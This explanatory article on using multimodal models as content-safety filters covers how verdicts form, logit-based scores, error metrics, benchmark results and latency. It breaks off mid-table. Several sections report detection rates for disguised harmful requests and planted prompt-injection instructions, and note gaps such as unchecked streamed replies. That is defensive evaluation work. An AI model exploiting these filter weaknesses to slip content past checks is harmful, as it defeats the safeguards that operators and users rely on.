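# Large Multimodal Models as Content-Safety Filters: Latency, Cost and Robustness

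## What is a multimodal filter, and how does it reach a verdict?

A content-safety filter is an automated system that decides, while a service is running, whether to allow a piece of content, block it or send it for review. Social platforms filter what their users upload, and AI companies filter the requests sent to their models and the models' replies. Older filters mostly handle one kind of material each, so a platform has separate systems for images and text. A multimodal filter puts both into a multimodal model, which is a large language model that also accepts images and sometimes video or audio. The model also receives a policy, the written rules defining what content is not allowed.

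Some threats are only apparent when an image and its caption are read together. Suppose someone posts a photograph of a kitchen knife on a chopping board with the caption "Saving this one for you, Anna." An image filter has no grounds for blocking the photograph, which could illustrate a recipe. A text filter has even less reason to block the caption, since the same words would be kind under a picture of a slice of cake. Each filter judges its own input correctly, but the threat is still published.

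Combining separate image and text scores afterwards does not solve this problem. Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020), in *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, built a test set at Facebook around it. Their examples include a skunk captioned "love the way you smell today" and a tumbleweed captioned "look how many people love you". Swapping the captions makes both memes merely odd. But if a filter adds an image score to a text score, the two mean memes have the same combined total as the two odd ones, so no cut-off can separate the mean pair from the odd pair. On the test set, where guessing gets 50%, averaging separate image and text scores reached 63.2% accuracy, hardly better than the text score alone (62.8%), while people reached 84.7%.

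Using one model for both picture and text is therefore necessary, but it is not enough. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) asked models to label image-text pairs as safe, borderline or unsafe. Accuracy was about 90% when the picture and text were both plainly unsafe. It dropped to between 20 and 55% when each was harmless alone and only the pair was unsafe, such as a picture of a rooftop with a remark about wondering what falling feels like. The newest models in that test date from 2025, but a drop that large still suggests that a model can take in both parts of a post and largely judge them separately.

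### From pixels to a first word

Most multimodal models have the same three components. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a list of numbers for each, describing what the patch shows in the context of its neighbours. A projector, usually a very small network, converts those lists into tokens, the units of a language model's input and output. A language model then processes the image tokens and the text tokens as one sequence.

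The projector also compresses the image features into fewer tokens. In the Qwen3-VL models, a two-layer network merges each two-by-two block of patch features into one visual token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Google's Gemma 3 compresses more heavily, reducing the 4,096 patches of an 896-by-896-pixel image to 256 tokens (Gu, Sie and colleagues, *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Other models vary the number of tokens with the size of the picture and may use well over a thousand for one image. More tokens preserve more detail, such as small print on a sign, but each one adds to the computing cost.

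Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), for example, is an image filter that Google trained from Gemma 3. Its input is an image followed by an instruction, which quotes one policy, such as the rule against sexually explicit content, and tells the model to say whether the image violates it, starting with "Yes" or "No". In Gemma 3, as Gu and colleagues explain, image tokens can draw on one another but not on text that comes after them. The model therefore encodes the image the same way whichever policy follows, and must compare the image with the policy later, at the text positions. This lets an operator store the encoded image and reuse it for several policies, as Google recommends.

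ShieldGemma 2 takes an image and the text of a policy, but no caption. Google also excludes harm that arises from an image combined with words printed on it from the model's scope. The knife example would therefore pass. The term "multimodal" only describes which inputs a filter can take, so an operator has to check separately whether it judges a picture and its caption together.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, traced where such a model represents its verdict at each layer. They made pairs of images that differ only in one small region (a traffic light turns red, a helmet has a crack), ran both through the model, and copied internal states from the safe run into the unsafe one to find which states flipped the answer. These states were at the edited region in early layers, at the text after the image in middle layers, and, from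 a point 54 to 70% of the way through the model, at the last position of the input, from which the model produces its answer.

In 78 cases in the same experiment, a model judged an unsafe image to be safe. In 61 of those, it still correctly answered a plain question about the hazard, such as "Is the traffic light red?" The information was in the model but had mostly failed to pass from the image to the text positions. The benchmark has only 117 pairs, and the researchers traced general-purpose models rather than trained filters. If the pattern holds more widely, a better vision encoder would fix only a minority of these misses.

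After the vision encoder, the model works in two phases, and speed and cost depend mostly on how the work is divided between them. In prefill, the model processes the whole input, including the image tokens and the policy, largely in parallel. In decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time, and each further token requires another pass through the model. *A Matter of Stages* (2026) points out that prefill already yields the first output token. A filter that answers in one word therefore finishes almost as soon as it has processed the input. The filter in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) does this by writing a single token for "allow" or "block". *RealGuard* (2026) measured an average of 3.4 tokens for Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta. Reasoning mode loses this advantage because the model writes out its analysis before the verdict, and every token of analysis adds another sequential pass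 (*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, 2026).

### From yes or no to a score

A bare "Yes" tells the operator nothing about how close the call was. But the model does not produce the word directly. It first computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely to come next. The filter can skip the word and use the two logits that matter:

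s = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

Suppose the question is whether the post violates the policy, and the logits are l_yes = 2.0 and l_no = 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(0.5) is 1.65, and s = 7.39 / 9.04 = 0.82. The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, here 1.5, so logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same score.

The operator then sets a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 is the same as taking the more likely word, and the filter blocks this post. At 0.9 it lets the post through, since a score of 0.9 needs a gap of about 2.2 between the log-likelihoods. Many operators would want two thresholds, with scores between them going to human reviewers. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same one-token score at TikTok. *ShieldGemma 2* divides the log-likelihoods by a temperature before taking the exponentials (a temperature of 2 would turn the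 0.82 into 0.68) and adds a small constant that pulls every score towards 0.5.

Whether a high score indicates a violation depends on the question. In Google's prompt "Yes" means a violation, whereas Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues ask whether the combination is safe, so their "Yes" means there is no violation. The formula also leaves out every other token, which is harmless when "Yes" and "No" take nearly all the probability. They took at least 99.7% in the three main models of that experiment, but as little as 42% in another model, Muse Glimmer. The scores would also have to be calibrated against labelled examples before 0.82 could be taken to mean that 82% of posts with that score break the rules.

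### Three kinds of filter

A conventional classifier is a smaller model that outputs scores for a fixed list of categories. Its developers choose the list during training, so adding a rule requires new labelled data and retraining. Wang and colleagues report that these classifiers reliably flag explicit material but often miss implied violations, such as subtle misinformation or suggestive imagery.

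A guard model is a language model or multimodal model trained specifically to label content as safe or unsafe. It usually takes the policy as part of its input. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) deleted the violated category from the prompt in some training examples and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to follow the policy in the prompt instead of a memorised one. *ShieldGemma 2* accepts any policy an operator writes, but Google trained it on only three, covering sexual content, violence and dangerous activities.

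The remaining option is a general-purpose model that an operator turns into a filter using only a prompt. It needs no training, and the operator can change the policy in an afternoon. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares all of these options, including two general-purpose models given only a short instruction to classify.

Content filters developed in roughly this order. Platforms began with hash matching, which compares a file's fingerprint with a list of known banned items and so cannot detect an image that nobody has listed yet. Fixed classifiers could handle new material. In December 2023, Meta's Llama Guard moved the policy into the prompt, but only for text. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to images, and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended it to video and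 audio. The filter in *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, uses no separate guard and derives its verdict from the internal states of the model it protects.

An operator can use a hosted filter, such as OpenAI's free Moderation API, instead of running its own. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced the current version, which is based on GPT-4o. The filter is a large multimodal model, but developers use it like a conventional classifier. They send text, an image or both, and get back an overall flag and a score from 0 to 1 in each of thirteen fixed categories. OpenAI says it has calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood of a violation. It also warns in its current guide that it keeps upgrading the underlying model, so developers may need to reset thresholds they have tuned.

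Only six of the thirteen categories apply to images, and these cover violence, self-harm and adult sexual content. The hate, harassment and threat categories apply only to text, so an image sent alone scores 0 in them. The knife post's threat score would therefore depend only on the words "Saving this one for you, Anna". OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still lists the categories this way and gives accuracy figures only for text.

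### Three places to put it

On a social platform, the filter checks uploads before the audience sees them. Each upload is a finished item made by a stranger, usually with a caption and sometimes with sound.

An AI system has two more places for a filter. An input filter checks the user's prompt, including any attached image, before the main model starts work, so blocking a prompt there saves the cost of generating an answer. An output filter checks what the model has made. The reason to use both, according to Artificial Analysis, is that an innocent request can still produce an inappropriate picture. Inan and colleagues treat the two as separate tasks, with different instructions for Llama Guard, because a user typically asks for information while the system provides it.

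Output checks also raise a timing problem that input checks mostly avoid. OpenAI lets developers request moderation scores for the prompt and reply in the same call that generates the reply. But when the reply streams to the user, OpenAI delivers the scores only after the stream ends, and by then the user may have read the reply. *PGuard* addresses this by scoring the text as the model generates it, and its verdict on the prompt is ready before the reply begins.

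### Counting the errors

Wherever it is placed, a filter can fail in two ways, by passing harmful content or by flagging harmless content. Suppose it checks 10,000 posts and 100 of them are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Some evaluators instead report specificity, the share of harmless items that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 98%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 278, or 29%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.42.

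This filter has a false-positive rate of only 2% but a precision of just 29% because harmful posts are rare. On a test set that is half harmful, with the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would rise to 98% and its F1 to 0.88. Test sets often have a similar share of harmful content. In the ones Google built for *ShieldGemma 2*, between 32 and 67% of the images were harmful. A benchmark F1 score is therefore useful for comparing filters on that benchmark, but it is a poor guide to how many of a platform's flags will be correct.

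F1 also doesn't distinguish missed violations from false alarms. On Google's violence test, GPT-4o mini, a small general-purpose model from 2024, caught every violent image, but only 40% of the images it flagged were violent, for an F1 of 0.57. ShieldGemma 2 caught about 90% of the violent images, and 80% of the images it flagged were violent, for an F1 of 0.85. Most platforms would prefer ShieldGemma 2's result, but a service for small children might reasonably choose GPT-4o mini's because it missed no violent images.

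## Do large general-purpose models judge content better than small specialised ones?

The best small guard models catch as much plainly harmful text as the best general-purpose models and answer several times faster. Larger models are better at judging harmless requests that look like attacks. They may also be better at judging a picture and caption that are harmful only in combination, although a small model trained on such pairs can match them.

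Size and specialisation are separate properties, but most comparisons change both at once. Most guard models have fewer than 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) and the largest general-purpose models have far more, but some general-purpose models have only 3 billion. At equal size, training for the task helps. The 4-billion-parameter guard model in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reached an F1 of 0.81 on image-and-text prompts, against 0.68 for the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size.

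### The arguments on each side

The case for a large model begins with harmful content that looks harmless. A caption may allude to a massacre without naming it, and a filter that wasn't trained on the reference will let it through. Large models recognise more such references because they train on more material and can store more of it. They also need no labelled examples to start work, so each operator can write its own rule for the same model. A health forum, for example, can allow frank questions about sex that a children's game must block.

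The argument for a small model is that most platforms ban much the same things from one year to the next, so it can learn to recognise them from labelled examples and doesn't need most of the other knowledge a large model has. Labelled examples also show what a written policy leaves out, such as how a platform's reviewers decide close cases. At TikTok, Wang and colleagues found that an untuned multimodal model did worse than the company's older classifier, while a tuned one did much better.

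Operators also do not need a large model to change the rules by editing text, because guard models such as the one in *SingGuard* (2026) learn to follow whatever policy they are given.

### Plainly harmful text

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers on detection rate, false-positive rate, latency and cost. None of the three researchers sells filters, which is unusual in this field. They tested specialised filters alongside general-purpose models that had only a prompt.

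Their first test set has 1,400 requests to a chatbot: 100 harmful ones in each of 11 categories, from cyberattacks to self-harm, and 300 harmless ones. In most categories they wrote 30 of the 100 themselves, took 40 from published datasets and generated 30 with an uncensored language model. Two of the researchers approved every request, and they left out all borderline cases. A second set, for testing output filters, has 1,300 pairs of a request and a model-generated reply.

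Using generated requests risked biasing the comparison. In the first run, Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose model from the French company Mistral, had the highest detection rate by a wide margin, at about 97%. The researchers suspected that it was responding to a familiar style, because the requests came from a modified Mistral model. When they had another model paraphrase the requests, Ministral's rate dropped to 94%, while the other filters' rates changed little.

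The table lists the filters with the highest detection rates. Within each group, the differences in detection rate between the leader and the others are not statistically significant. In model names, a number followed by B gives the size in billions of parameters. The costs are for checking one item at a time.

| Content | Filter | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Latency | Cost per 1,000 checks |
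|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Qwen3Guard-8B | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.129 |
| Requests | gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.064 |
| Requests | Ministral 3B | General-purpose | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 s | $0.029 |
| Replies | Ministral 3B | General-purpose | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 s | $0.014 |
| Replies | Qwen3Guard-8B | Guard model | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 s | $0.086 |
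| Replies | GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 s | $0.950 |
| Replies | gpt-oss-120b | General-purpose | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 s | $0.107 |
| Replies | PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard model | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 s | $0.243 |

gpt-oss-120b has about fifteen times as many parameters as Qwen3Guard-8B but detected no more harmful requests. Each model caught some that the other missed, 40 for Qwen3Guard-8B and 23 for gpt-oss-120b. Even the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 92.7% of the harmful requests.

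But specialised training does not guarantee a good filter. OpenAI's moderation service caught 74.1% of the harmful requests, Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4%, and Google's ShieldGemma 2B, an older text filter (not the image filter ShieldGemma 2), caught 18.3%. The catch rate also depends on how an operator treats the filter's output. Qwen3Guard can label a request safe, unsafe or controversial, and its 94.9% counts "controversial" as harmful. If an operator let controversial requests through, the rate would fall to 82.3%, a much larger difference than any gap between the top scorers.

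The researchers gave the general-purpose models one short instruction to output 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, with no policy, and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. A fuller prompt did not reliably help, even though the short one seems to deny these models their main advantage. Adding a longer instruction and a description of the 11 categories lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on requests from 93.9% to 89.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 74.5% to 84.5%. The prompt therefore partly explains Claude's low ranking, and an operator would have to try several prompts on each model it considers.

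The specialised filters were faster, with a median latency about a fifth that of the general-purpose models. Part of that gap is network time, because the researchers ran many of the specialised filters on rented hardware and reached the general-purpose models over the internet. Among filters reached over the internet, the specialised ones were still about three times as fast.

The cost advantage of specialised filters is less certain. In an earlier abstract covering 28 systems, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Waibl and colleagues described these filters as about ten times cheaper on ordinary harmful content. They withdrew that claim in the later version and concluded that cost depends more on how an operator runs a model than on its type. Qwen3Guard-8B cost twice as much as gpt-oss-120b when it checked requests one at a time, partly because gpt-oss-120b's provider already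 shares its hardware among many customers. When the researchers ran Qwen3Guard on a cheaper processor in batches of 512 requests, its cost fell from $0.129 to $0.004 per 1,000 requests, about a fifteenth of gpt-oss-120b's.

Size also matters little among guard models. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 of them on 79,331 English text samples and found no significant correlation between size and recall (r = 0.21). A Qwen guard model with 4 billion parameters had the highest recall, 84.0%, while the largest model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, had 24.9%.

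Yet the same gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 89.0% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O. The two tests use very different definitions of harm. Most of Harsh and colleagues' samples were labelled by an automatic toxicity score, which can count rude language as harmful. On those labels, the winning Qwen model also flagged 46% of the safe samples. Llama Guard 4 missed 19% of the violent samples and 88% of the profane ones. A filter whose policy allows swearing would produce the same pattern. Harsh and colleagues attribute the pattern to a weakness with implicit harm, but swearing is hardly implicit. For an operator choosing between guard models, size therefore matters less than whether a model's definition of harm matches the operator's own.

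### Disguised requests

Some users disguise a harmful request so that a filter will not recognise it. A useful filter has to catch these requests without blocking harmless ones that have the same unusual form. Waibl and colleagues tested whether 14 general-purpose models and five specialised attack detectors could do this, using 19,049 prompts, 1,945 of them harmless.

Here the general-purpose models did better. The median specialised detector flagged 50.4% of the harmless prompts, compared with 14.2% for the median general-purpose model. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught the most attacks (95.3%) but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and flagged 15.9%. The researchers attribute this to the detectors reacting to the form of a request, while general-purpose models respond more to its content.

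That result does not show that guard models in general fail on disguised requests. The researchers tested each specialised filter only on the task it was mainly built for, so they did not run this test on Qwen3Guard or PolyGuard. They also counted a flag on a harmless disguised prompt as an error. Some operators would choose to block all disguised prompts, reasoning that few ordinary users write that way, and would consider many of these flags correct.

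Newer or larger general-purpose models mostly raise fewer false alarms, with little improvement in detection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts, down from 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, while both caught about 77% of the attacks. Ministral 14B flagged 9.7% of them, compared with 29.3% for Ministral 3B, but caught fewer attacks (68.3% against 74.4%). The gpt-oss models were an exception, with the 120-billion-parameter version catching 88.2% of attacks and the 20-billion-parameter version 67.3%. No model handled every type of disguise, and 17 of the 19 systems caught less than half of the harmful requests that used one type.

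These gains come with higher latency and cost. The median general-purpose model took 37 times as long as the median specialised detector. GPT-5.2 took 1.25 seconds per prompt and cost $1.05 per 1,000 prompts. The gpt-oss-120b model performed almost as well for $0.14 per 1,000 prompts, but took twice as long as GPT-5.2.

Specialised detectors still outperform general-purpose models on prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model do something its user did not ask for. PIGuard, a small open detector, caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of harmless texts. Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of injections but flagged 14.4% of harmless texts. The best general-purpose model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 69.2% of injections.

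The prompt probably explains some of that gap. Waibl and colleagues asked the general-purpose models whether a text was harmful, and an injected instruction can be harmless in itself. On one of their two injection datasets, GPT-5.2 caught 96.0%, close to PIGuard's 99.0%, but on the other, where many of the injected instructions are mild, it caught 36.5% and PIGuard 85.2%. Asking the models about injected instructions might narrow the difference, but nobody has tried it on these datasets.

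### Changing rules and overlapping violations

BELLS-O requires a filter to give one verdict under one fixed definition of harm. But platforms have different rules, and one post can break several of them. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 general-purpose models on both problems, again using only English text. Three language models labelled the samples, and human experts settled cases where all three disagreed.

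Of the first task's 1,400 texts, 980 break at least one rule, and 81% of those break more than one. A model has to name every violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on micro-F1, which pools all the labels so that common violations dominate, but only 0.54 on macro-F1, which gives every category equal weight. The set contains 575 insults and 34 cases of drug abuse, so a model can do well on micro-F1 by finding the insults and missing other violations in the same texts.

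This weakness does limited damage in a filter that only blocks or allows posts, because one violation is enough to block a post. It matters more when the next step depends on the category, for example if threats go to a specialist team and insults only lead to a warning.

In the second task, the models judged 2,000 texts under four sets of rules, written for news livestream comments, an esports chat, shop reviews and a programming forum. Anything the rules did not forbid was allowed. GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 under the shop's rules and 0.51 under the esports rules, which permit most insults. Dong and colleagues conclude that models tend to react to offensive words even when the rules allow them.

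That is plausible, but some of the drop is probably because fewer texts break the esports chat's rules, which lowers precision even if error rates stay the same. The shop bans all insults, the most common violation in the data, while the esports chat bans only insults about gender and a few kinds of hate and discrimination.

Larger models brought modest gains. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 0.58 across the four sets of rules, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 0.60. GPT-5 was among the best on both tasks but was slow and expensive. Reasoning mode had mixed effects. It cut DeepSeek's macro-F1 on overlapping violations from 0.57 to 0.47 and raised its average latency from 10 to 70 seconds, but improved the model's F1 on changing rules from 0.60 to 0.65. GLM-4.5 did slightly worse on both tasks with reasoning on. Adding two worked examples to the prompt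 was a cheaper way to improve F1 on changing rules, raising it by 0.03 on average.

GMP includes no guard models, so it cannot show whether a small model trained to follow changing policies would do better. But it weakens the claim that an operator can swap in new rules and expect a large model to apply them faithfully. The models it tested date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such rules better.

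### Harm that arises only from the pair

BELLS-O and GMP contain no images, so they cannot settle the question for multimodal filters. *ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of 2,100 image-text pairs in which the image and the text are each harmless alone. One example of the harm it covers is bringing chrysanthemums to a wedding, which is deeply offensive in cultures that associate the flowers with mourning. For most of the pairs, GPT-4o split a harmful scenario into a harmless text and a harmless image description, an image generator made the picture, and people checked the result.

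The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose multimodal model with 7 billion parameters, on 4,238 examples, half of them harmless. The resulting guard model, ShieldVLM, writes an analysis of the picture, the text and their combination before giving a verdict. The table shows accuracy on posts, prompts to a chatbot, and prompts together with the chatbot's reply, where guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

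| Filter | Posts | Prompts | Prompts with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldVLM (7B, trained on such pairs) | 89.1% | 91.2% | 74.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.1% | 89.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 87.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before this training | 55.7% | 65.7% | 51.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | not tested | 52.1% | 51.6% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.4% |

Before the special training, the larger models were far ahead, with GPT-4o beating the 7-billion-parameter model by 19 points on posts. Training then raised the small model's score by 33 points, which put it in front. The two existing specialised filters performed close to chance because their developers had trained them mainly on explicit harm. For this kind of content, relevant training examples evidently matter more than size or whether a model is called a "guard model".

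ShieldVLM's lead is probably smaller than it looks, because its test pairs come from the same source as its training pairs. The harmless training posts were captioned photographs from a standard collection, while nearly all the harmful ones had generated pictures, so the model could have learned to tell them apart partly by style. On posts from other datasets, where the harm was explicit and therefore easier to spot, its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 14 points to 2.

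Cui and colleagues also trained a version that gives a verdict without any analysis. Its average accuracy on their own kind of pairs was almost the same as that of the version with analysis (84.2% versus 85.0%), but on the other datasets it was lower (83.7% versus 89.2%). They suspect this version relied on superficial patterns. The written analysis may therefore be worth the extra time mainly for content unlike the training data.

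Such shortcuts are common in image-text benchmarks. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) gave a simple classifier a blank grey image in place of each photograph from one public benchmark. The classifier still ranked a random harmful example above a random harmless one at least 96% of the time, so the text alone was usually enough to tell them apart. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a filter can combine a picture with its caption.

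Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, ruled out one of these shortcuts by printing a harmful caption on one copy of a picture and a harmless caption on another. The picture alone therefore cannot reveal the answer, though the tone of the captions still might. With a simple prompt, GPT-5.5 reached a macro-F1 of 81.1 out of 100. Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored between 45.9 and 67.3, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored lowest. Guessing would score 50. The open models flagged too many harmless pairs.

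Most of GPT-5.5's lead disappeared when the researchers changed the prompt to make the models describe the picture and the text separately before considering them together. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model from which Cui and colleagues made ShieldVLM, rose from 47.6 to 75.6, and GPT-5.5 fell to 77.7. The open models could already describe both parts but had failed to connect them. Similarly, the models in Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues' study often recognised a hazard but still judged the image safe.

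The better prompt lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 53.0 to 49.8 on the Facebook memes that Kiela and colleagues collected, which often depend on outside knowledge. GPT-5.5 scored highest on these memes, with 71.7 under the simple prompt, while the best open model reached 64.7 under any prompt. This fits the argument that large models benefit from being able to recognise more references, although GPT-5.5 differs from the open models in more than size.

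Small trained detectors may also perform poorly on new kinds of material. Saha and colleagues trained one such detector, ProCap, on harmful memes about COVID-19. It scored 80.8 on other memes from the same set, but 47.3 on the Facebook memes and 49.8 on political ones. A platform that trains a small model on last year's harmful memes could see a similar drop when a new kind appears.

### Content that justifies a larger model

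A guard model of 8 billion parameters or fewer already matches the best results at detecting explicit threats, sexual material and requests for dangerous instructions in ordinary text, so a larger model is not justified for these. There is less evidence for explicit images, but Google's violence test in the previous section and the Nemotron result both favour a small trained model over a comparable general-purpose one.

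Suspicious-looking requests are a better use for a large general-purpose model, if the operator cares about wrongly blocked users. At the median rates in BELLS-O, a specialised detector would wrongly flag 504 of 1,000 harmless requests that have the form of an attack, while a general-purpose model would wrongly flag 142. Such requests are a small part of most services' traffic, so it may be practical to run a slow and expensive check on them. Prompt injection should stay with a dedicated detector.

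New rules and new kinds of image-text harm also justify a larger model. When a rule is a day old or a meme has just appeared, there are no labelled examples to train a small filter on, and an untrained one does badly. But this advantage can be brief. Training ShieldVLM took 4,238 examples and about an hour and a half on four processors, and it learned from analyses that GPT-4o wrote and people checked. An operator could likewise have a large model judge a new kind of content first, have reviewers correct its verdicts, and train a small model on the results. The large model would then be needed mainly for content that keeps changing faster than the operator can collect examples, such as political memes.

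## How long does a check take, and can the wait be hidden?

A small guard model that answers in a word or two can check an image and its text in under a tenth of a second on a fast processor. Operators can usually hide that wait by running the check while the user is waiting for something else. A model that writes an analysis first can take several seconds, which is much harder to hide, and the analysis adds little accuracy for most content.

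### Where the time goes

The latency of a check is the sum of five parts:

latency = network and queue + image preparation + vision encoding + prefill + (n − 1) × t

Image preparation means decoding the file and resizing the picture. In the last part, n is the number of output tokens and t is the time per token. The factor is n − 1 because prefill already produces the first token.

Suppose a filter checks a captioned image against a written policy. The image takes 256 tokens, the caption 44 and the policy 700. The times below are illustrative, but plausible for a model with a few billion parameters on a data-centre processor.

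| Part | Three-token verdict | 300-token analysis, then the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Network and queue | 30 ms | 30 ms |
| Image preparation | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Vision encoding | 15 ms | 15 ms |
| Prefill of 1,000 tokens | 25 ms | 25 ms |
| Further output at 5 ms per token | 10 ms | 1,510 ms |
| Total | 90 ms | 1,590 ms |

In the short check, 80 of the 90 ms pass before the first token appears, so a closer server or a shorter policy makes the check noticeably faster. When the model also writes an analysis, output takes 95% of the time, so little else is worth optimising.

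The effect of image resolution depends on the model. Gemma 3 shrinks a large upload to its standard size, so the extra pixels only add preparation time. In a model whose token count grows with image size, doubling the width and height quadruples the number of patches to encode and tokens to prefill. Sampling a one-minute video at one frame per second gives 60 images, which at the rates above would need up to 900 ms of vision encoding and about 400 ms of prefill.

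A long policy can add less time than its length suggests. If the policy is the same for every item and comes before the image in the input, the server can store its work on the policy and reuse it in later checks. ShieldGemma 2 puts the image first, so the server has to process the policy again for every new image.

Concurrent requests lengthen the queue, but they also let the server use its processor more efficiently. Each decoding step has to read the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve every request in a batch. The server therefore completes more checks per second, though each check may take longer.

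Batching also explains why published estimates of the delay from reasoning differ so widely. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) ran an 8-billion-parameter text guard on eight processors with batching. The average time per item was 19 ms without reasoning and about 51 ms with it (171% more). *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* timed individual verdicts from GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter multimodal guard that reasons before it answers. The median time was 10.1 seconds, for about 238 tokens. That is about 150 times as long as the 68 ms taken by ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard that generates no text.

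No 8-billion-parameter model writes 300 tokens in 51 ms, so that figure must be the total running time divided among many simultaneous requests. It indicates how much processor time reasoning uses, while the 10 seconds is closer to what one user would wait. The 10 seconds is probably pessimistic, though, because it works out to about 43 ms per token, and a faster processor with better serving software could be several times faster.

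Means and medians also don't show how long the slowest few percent of requests take, and those are the ones users notice. Suppose 1% of checks take more than two seconds. A conversation with 20 prompts and 20 replies needs 40 checks, so about a third of such conversations would include at least one of these waits (1 − 0.99^40 = 0.33).

The operator also needs a rule for checks that exceed a time limit. Releasing the content unchecked creates a gap in the filter, while blocking it penalizes users when the server is busy. Slow requests are also unlikely to be a random sample. Long videos, large images and cases on which a reasoning model writes at length all take longer to check, so releasing content after a time limit could let some of the hardest cases through unchecked.

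### What a published latency figure leaves out

Artificial Analysis measured latency by sending each guard model 450 prompts, one at a time, after 20 discarded warm-up requests. It ran nearly all the models on similar Nvidia B200-class processors and timed the complete answer on the machine running the model. This is a fair way to rank the models, but it excludes time spent on the network and in the queue. The prompts were also text only, so there was no image to prepare or encode. The figures therefore cover only two of the five parts above, prefill and output.

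The exception was OpenAI's hosted moderation service, whose time includes network delay and so can't be compared with the rest. Network delay also accounts for part of the latency gap between specialised and general-purpose models in BELLS-O.

Artificial Analysis ran the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the models compared. It says it did the analysis independently, and it published its prompts and settings so others can check the results. The accuracy scores come from 7,232 text prompts and no replies. An operator could use the comparison to choose a text filter for prompts, but would have to run its own tests to learn how long it takes to check an uploaded image.

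### Nemotron 3.5 on images and text

NVIDIA's own tests of Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety include images. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* describes a 4-billion-parameter guard model that NVIDIA trained from Gemma 3 to work in 12 languages. The model takes a user's text, at most one image and, optionally, the chatbot's reply and a policy written by the operator. It cannot take video, audio or multi-page documents.

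The model has two modes, which the operator selects with a marker in the input. In direct mode it labels the prompt and any reply as safe or unsafe, and can list the violated categories. In reasoning mode it writes a short analysis first. NVIDIA's standard template places the image before the policy, so a server must process the policy again for each new image.

NVIDIA timed direct mode on one H100 processor with one request at a time.

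| Input | Model | Time to first token | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | Nemotron 3.5 | 60 ms | 76 ms |
| Image and text | Llama Guard 4 | 99 ms | 118 ms |
| Text with a custom policy | Nemotron 3.5 | 17 ms | 33 ms |
| Text with a custom policy | Llama Guard 4 | 21 ms | 44 ms |

Nemotron took 16 ms to finish after the first token, with or without an image. Inputs with images took 43 ms longer to reach that token, which fits the breakdown above, although the inputs with and without images came from different test sets. Llama Guard 4 has three times as many parameters as Nemotron but took only about one and a half times as long on images. Shrinking a model therefore reduces its latency by a smaller proportion than its size.

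NVIDIA also compared accuracy, measured as F1 on harmful content. VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench contain requests with images, and the other three test sets are text only.

| Test | Nemotron 3.5 | Llama Guard 4 | OpenAI moderation | Qwen3Guard | Gemma 3 4B |
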